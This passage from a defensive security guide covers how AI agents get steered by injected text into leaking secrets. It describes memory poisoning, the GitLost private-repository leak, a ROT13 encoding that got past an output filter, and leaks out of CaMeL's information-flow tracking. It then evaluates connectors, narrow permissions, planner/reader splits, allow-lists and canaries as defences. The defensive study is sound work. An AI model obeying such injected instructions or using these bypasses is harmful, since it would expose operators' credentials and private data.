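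Most of the attacks that failed in later positions did so because the agent finished its task without reading the text. Every task needed only three tool calls, so the agent usually didn't reach a text in the fourth or fifth result. When the agent did read the text, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 runs in first position, four of seven in second and two of seven in third. These runs are too few to show whether later texts are also less persuasive. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the text in any position, partly because it sometimes answered without using tools.

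The formula should therefore use the number of texts the agent actually reads, which the operator can count from its transcripts. Capping the agent's steps might reduce that number, but Rashidi's results don't settle whether a cap helps. The abstract reports a stable success rate across caps of three, five and seven steps, while the study's summary of its design gives rates of 10%, 65% and 65%.

Surrounding a hostile text with harmless ones does not reliably protect an agent. *ObliInjection* (2025) found that attacks designed for a single source worked poorly when the agent combined text from many sources, but that an attack designed for many sources remained highly effective even when only one was contaminated.

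### Poisoned memory

An agent that saves part of a hostile comment in its notes may read the instruction again in every later run. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, model how this risk accumulates. They write p_w for the chance that one interaction with outside content puts a poisoned entry in memory where the agent can later retrieve it, and N(t) for the number of such interactions up to time *t*. The chance of at least one poisoned entry is then

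1 − (1 − p_w)^N(t),

which approaches 1 as long as p_w stays above zero.

The same calculation gives the probability that the agent's memory is poisoned. For example, if 1% of texts are hostile and the agent saves the harmful part of 10% of those, p_w is 0.1%. The issue-answering agent then has a 4.9% chance of a poisoned memory after one day, 77.7% after thirty days and 98.9% after ninety. A poisoned entry causes a leak only if the agent later retrieves it and follows it, but the agent may retrieve it many times. If the agent reads a poisoned note in 30 later runs, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a leak, the probability of at least one leak is 96%.

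Xu and colleagues describe their formula as a stylised model, not an estimate of risk in actual use. It assumes independent trials and no detection or deletion. They note that checking where an entry came from, restricting what the agent may save and filtering what it retrieves would all reduce the risk.

A poisoned entry can remain effective in a large memory because retrieval software selects entries that match the current question, and an attacker can write the poisoned entry to match. Xu and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, an attack that succeeded 90% of the time by adding five malicious texts per targeted question to a store of millions of documents.

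Deletion changes the long-term result. If the issue-answering agent's notes expire after seven days, only the last 350 texts can have left a poisoned entry in its memory. On the same assumptions, the chance that the memory is poisoned on any given day levels off at

1 − 0.999^350 = 29.5%,

instead of continuing to rise. That holds only if the agent doesn't copy old notes into new ones. If it writes a fresh summary of its memory every week, a poisoned instruction can survive in the summary after the original note has expired.

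## Removing the secret or limiting its use

An agent can't reveal a secret it can't reach, however many hostile texts it reads. The operator should therefore first try to move each secret in the inventory out of the agent's reach, then limit what the agent can do with the access it still has. More complicated defences are for secrets and private data that have to stay in the context.

### Giving the agent a name instead of a key

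A *connector name* is a label that the model uses to ask for an authenticated request while the secret stays in separate software. The issue-answering agent's operator could store the repository token in such software under the name "project-issues", along with the one address it may go to, api.github.com. A request would then take these steps:

1. The model writes a call that names the connector and asks for the comments on issue 212.
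2. The agent's software passes the request, which contains no token, to the software that holds the secrets.
3. That software looks up the name and compares the request's destination with the address on record.
4. If they match, it adds the token to the request's authorization header and sends the request to GitHub. If they don't, the request goes out without the token or not at all.
5. GitHub checks the token and returns the comments.
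6. The comments enter the agent's context, but the token doesn't.

If a stranger gets this agent to post "the token from your configuration", the agent posts only "project-issues", which is useless outside the operator's system.

OpenAI's *Shell*, a guide for developers whose agents run commands in OpenAI's containers, describes a similar feature. The model sees a placeholder such as $API_KEY, and separate software substitutes the real key only in requests to approved sites. The guide's example sends a dummy key to httpbin.org, a service that repeats the headers it receives, and asks the model to report what it sees. The key will end up in the context unless the software also removes it from the response, which the guide doesn't mention. An operator should test for this leak with a canary, including in error messages.

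Kenney and colleagues tested their employer's version, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They ran one experiment with a GitHub connector and another with a connector for the St. Louis Federal Reserve's economic-data service. Before starting, they wrote down a prediction for each of 16 probes, and all 16 predictions were correct. The agent's code found no credentials in its environment variables or the usual files, and it couldn't reach the cloud metadata services.

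The study's positive control was a request to GitHub that had to succeed. It did, although the code that made the request contained no token. The negative controls were requests to three services that repeat back what they receive, and to OpenAI's API, which the connectors were not meant for. The three services received no token, and OpenAI rejected the requests as unauthenticated. The study needed both kinds of control because a test environment without a network connection would have passed the negative ones, and a product that attached the token to every request would have passed the positive one.

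The economic-data connector didn't work because it put the key in a header, while the service expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues scored functionality and security separately so that a failure like this would not count as either a security pass or a security failure. However, it does make the first experiment's negative controls less informative, since there is no evidence that the connector could authenticate anywhere.

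The researchers ran the tests in their own account. They didn't try redirects, a hostile destination or any prompt injection, and they say the most valuable next step would be to run an established injection benchmark. Their results are reasonable evidence that the arrangement can work, but they provide little evidence of how well it resists an attacker.

Keeping every secret in one place also makes that place more attractive to thieves. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets customers had stored for their hosted applications.

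### What a steered agent can do without the secret

The separate software adds the token to any request that its rules allow, so an agent steered by an attacker can still use the token's permissions. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats with and without their product, multiplying likelihood by impact on scales of 1 to 5. With the product, the score fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for indirect prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for a connector with too many permissions. These scores are the researchers' judgments of their own employer's product, not measurements, though they openly reported where it helped little.

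GitHub's Agentic Workflows feature runs AI agents on repository tasks. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the company wanted these agents to have no access to secrets and put the tokens in separate containers. In July 2026, Noma Labs, a security research group, disclosed an attack on the feature called GitLost. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), an attacker could obtain data from private repositories by posting one crafted issue in a public one. The agent read the private repository and put its contents in a public comment.

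Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to a misconfigured workflow, while The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports the researchers' view that no code fix exists. Both can be right, because the operator had let an agent that reads public issues also read private files and post publicly. If one of those files had contained a password, the attacker could have obtained it too.

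**Narrow permissions** limit this kind of harm. A token that can read only one public repository can't be used to read a private one, whatever request the agent sends. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, with checks outside the model on each request's destination, method, path and volume. This means more tokens and rules to maintain, and the agent will fail when a task needs a permission nobody anticipated. Narrow permissions also don't prevent misuse of the permissions the agent has, so an agent allowed to post comments can still post a misleading one.

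**Short-lived tokens** limit how long a thief can use a copy. When HD Moore planted fake keys in prompts, thieves tried some of them within hours, so a token that expired after ten minutes might have been useless by then. A thief with an automated script could still use it immediately. Expiry also doesn't stop a steered agent from misusing the token while it is valid. The operator needs software to issue new tokens, and that software needs its own longer-lived credential. A long task may fail if its token expires partway through.

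**Approval** by a person can stop a harmful action that the permissions allow. It works best when the person sees the exact action, such as the full text of a comment and the issue it will appear on, and the software then carries out only that action. A general approval to "post comments" would also cover any comment a stranger later steers the agent into posting. If the issue-answering agent writes 40 replies a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the reviewer will spend 20 minutes a day on approvals and will probably become less attentive. Kenney and colleagues would require approval only for riskier actions, such as deleting, publishing outside the organisation and changing permissions.

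### Separating the reader from the secret

Some private values can't be moved into separate software. An agent that operates an old program through its screen may have to type a password, and an agent that answers questions about private records needs those records. In such cases, the operator can split the agent so that the part that reads outside text never has the private value.

In 2023, Willison proposed the *dual LLM pattern*, which divides an agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and selects which tools to call, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools, and returns only a value such as a date or a summary.

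CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), develops this idea further. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program, and an interpreter (software that runs the program line by line) keeps track of where every value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of a plan for telling Bob about a meeting:

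1. Read the messages in a workplace channel.
2. Ask the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them.
3. Send that address the text "Meeting at 3pm".

The privileged model writes all three lines without seeing the messages. The interpreter then runs them and labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. If a message in the channel contains an instruction to upload a password file, the interpreter doesn't upload it, because the plan has no upload step.

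However, a message could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. The plan would be unchanged, but the text would go to the wrong person. Before each tool call, CaMeL therefore checks a policy, such as a rule that recipients' addresses must come from a trusted source. That rule would stop this attack, but it would also block a run with no attack, because Bob's real address comes from the same messages.

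This helps explain why turning on the policies halved CaMeL's success at the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo's banking tests, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They also found two ways for information to escape the tracking. One uses a variable that the program changes only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. The other uses a loop outside the tracked program that retries after a policy blocks an action. Whether a block occurred can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated retries can reveal the rest.

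A stranger would first have to get such code into the plan, which separating the two models is meant to prevent. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a computer-checked proof that labelled information can't leak in these ways, apart from limited exceptions such as whether a program finishes. Their agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs, and did ordinary tasks about as well as CaMeL did without its policies.

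Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the plan runs. Their software maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as never messaging an untrusted recipient. If it finds one, it can reject the plan before any tool runs and ask the model for a better one. The map may include paths the program would never take, so the check can also reject safe plans.

### When protected agents pass data to each other

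Protecting each agent with CaMeL does not fully protect a group of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent queried a database, an orchestrator summarised the result, and a third agent sent messages. The user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the same data to an outside address.

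The first two agents handled the planted text as untrusted data and kept to their plans. The orchestrator then put its summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. That agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues give each message between agents two parts, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's privileged model can't see. The interpreter blocks any attempt to put a tool's output in the instruction part. They tested this with five models, each on 949 attacked tasks:

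| Protection | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate channels between agents | 0.0% |

The 12.9% comes mostly from GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). Without protection, 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, so these attacks were too weak to show much benefit from protection for newer models. The researchers also turned off all policies on data, so the zero applies only to attempts to add actions to a plan, not to attempts to corrupt an action already in it.

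On a separate set of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Stronger models seem to cope better with having to write a plan before seeing the data.

Other systems label the agent's whole context instead of individual values. *SPA* (2026) describes one called FIDES, which combines the labels of everything the planning model has seen and blocks tool calls that the combined labels don't permit. If the issue-answering agent read one private file and one stranger's comment, its context would be labeled both confidential and untrusted, and a strict policy would forbid every public reply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem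 label explosion, in which labels spread until they apply to everything.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes a finer check. Its software logs which private records an agent has read, and a separate language model compares them with each outgoing message. This can catch a paraphrase that a search for exact text would miss. The agent can't switch off the check, but the separate model can still be wrong.

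### Comparing the defences on one agent

Rahman and Kim compared several defences on a small agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, using the disguised attack pages from their other experiments. Channel separation put the page in a part of the prompt reserved for untrusted text. SecAlign is a version of the model that its developers trained to ignore injected instructions. A destination allow-list blocked the agent from sending data to any host except the trusted one. In the planner/reader split, one model chose the tool call without seeing the page, while another summarised the page without having the secret.

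| Defence | Disguised attacks that leaked the secret |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Channel separation | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| Destination allow-list | 0% |
| Planner/reader split | 0% |

Both zeros follow from the setup. A leak meant sending the secret to an untrusted host, and the allow-list blocked every such transfer. With the split, the page could influence only the reader, which didn't have the secret. Rahman and Kim consider one slip by the planner in 100 runs more informative than that zero. The planner never saw the page, so the page can't have caused the slip. A model that holds a secret can make mistakes even without an attacker.

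The other three results are measurements. SecAlign resisted a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the original model obeyed it in all 20, so a faulty set-up alone doesn't explain SecAlign's poor result. SecAlign was trained for ordinary text tasks, so its failure to protect a secret in an agent with tools doesn't mean it fails at its original purpose.

The channel separation result doesn't show that separating channels makes an agent less safe. Rahman and Kim attribute the differences among the first three rows to variation between runs. The 17.6-point range is larger than the 13-point variation they cite, but each row is a single run that reused a few pages, so the order of the rows is still uncertain.

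The split preserved 90% of the agent's usefulness, meaning that nine of ten summaries of harmless pages mentioned the main people or things on the page. Ten summaries are too few for a precise estimate, and the task was easy for this design because the planner didn't need to know what the page contained. An agent that has to choose its next step based on what it reads would lose more usefulness.

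In a separate experiment on gpt-4o, Rahman and Kim tested a filter that decoded several common encodings before searching outgoing data for the secret. It caught the secret in every encoding they had designed it to handle. They then tried ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and the secret got past the filter in all 20 trials. An allow-list would have blocked these transfers, because it checks only where data is going.

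An allow-list doesn't stop leaks through an approved site, as Guan's attacks on GitHub showed. OpenAI advises approving only sites that attackers can't use to receive data, but the issue-answering agent has to use GitHub, so the operator also needs to restrict what the agent can do there.

### Planting canaries

A canary can reveal a leak that the other defences failed to stop. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, studied canaries, which they call honeytokens, in an agent's context. Suppose the context contains *m* real credentials and *k* fake ones, and an attacker who can't tell them apart gets the agent to reveal one at random. If the detector misses a revealed fake with probability β, the chance of detection is

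(k / (m + k)) × (1 − β).

This gives a 79% chance with one real token, four fakes and the 1% miss rate from their small test. If the operator has moved the real token into separate software, *m* is zero and the chance rises to 99%, because the agent has only fakes to reveal. Canaries therefore work particularly well alongside connectors.

The formula assumes that the attacker chooses blindly. If the system prompt identifies one token as the key for GitHub, an attacker can ask for it. In Chauhan and Revankar's mixed benchmark, searching the output for canaries caught only 30% of attacks, though it raised no false alarms. The researchers also wrote a small test of 50 synthetic conversations in which the secret leaked slowly over many turns. Canaries alone caught 6% of these, while a monitor that added up suspected leakage caught 90%.

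The search also covered only the agent's written answers, not the arguments of its tool calls, where agents use most of their credentials. An operator should search those too, and use canaries that raise an alarm when somebody tries them. The alarm usually comes after the leak, so the operator still needs a way to stop the agent and replace the real secrets quickly.

### Redesigning the issue-answering agent

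GitHub's Agentic Workflows offer a useful pattern for the issue-answering agent, in which the agent can read but can only propose changes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes the software between the agent and a separate job with write permission. That job applies only the kinds of change the operator declared in advance, within set limits. GitHub also scans proposed changes for signs of an attack.

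The operator could rebuild the agent as follows:

1. **Replace both secrets.** The old repository token and model-provider key may still exist in transcripts, logs and providers' records.
2. **Move the new ones out of reach.** A proxy holds the model-provider key, sends it only to the provider, and enforces a daily spending limit. A connector holds a token that can only read this one public repository.
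3. **Separate writing from reading.** The agent proposes a reply and exits. Another job, with a short-lived token that can only comment on issues, posts at most one reply, and only on the issue that started the run. It removes web links first.
4. **Isolate the shell.** Commands run in a new container for each issue, with no secrets, private files or general network access. The operator supplies approved copies of the software packages the agent needs.
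5. **Limit web fetching.** The agent can open only addresses that appear in the issue, so it can't add data to an address. The fetching software can't reach the operator's internal network.
6. **Remove what persists.** The agent saves no notes, and the operator reviews changes to tool descriptions before installing them.
7. **Plant canaries** in the container and set an alarm for their use.

This agent will be less useful because it can't fix bugs itself, remember earlier conversations or install an unusual package to reproduce a fault. GitHub acknowledges that restricting coding agents involves this trade-off because they need many of the tools and files on the machines where they run. It gives its agents a read-only view of the machine and hides selected folders, but this protects only the folders that someone remembered to hide. GitHub also offers a filter based on how much the project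 trusts an author, but here it would remove many of the comments from strangers that the agent is meant to answer.

If these controls work as intended, the authors on the operator's list can still cause the following harm.

| Author | What they can still cause | What they can no longer do through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who comments on an issue | A false or offensive public reply on that issue, and model costs up to the daily limit | Obtain either secret, change code, or influence replies to other issues |
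| Anyone who can write a linked web page | The same, if the agent opens the page | The same |
| The author of a software package the agent runs | False test results and wasted computing time, and control of the container during that run | Obtain secrets or contact an outside server, unless the code escapes the container |
| A tool's maker | Bad replies on every issue, and misuse of any data or access the tool itself has | Change the description without review |
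| A project member who can edit the workflow | Anything, since they can restore the old permissions | – |

The model provider and any reseller can still read the issue text and the agent's draft replies, but they no longer see the repository token. Anyone who breaks into the proxy or the connector software can get the secrets without steering the agent.

The most serious harm a stranger could still cause is probably a reply that tells users to install a malicious package, because it would appear under the project's name. Removing links wouldn't prevent this, since users can install a package by name. The operator could require approval for any reply that contains a command or names a package. That would take much less time than checking all 40 replies, although a reviewer may not recognise a malicious package by its name.
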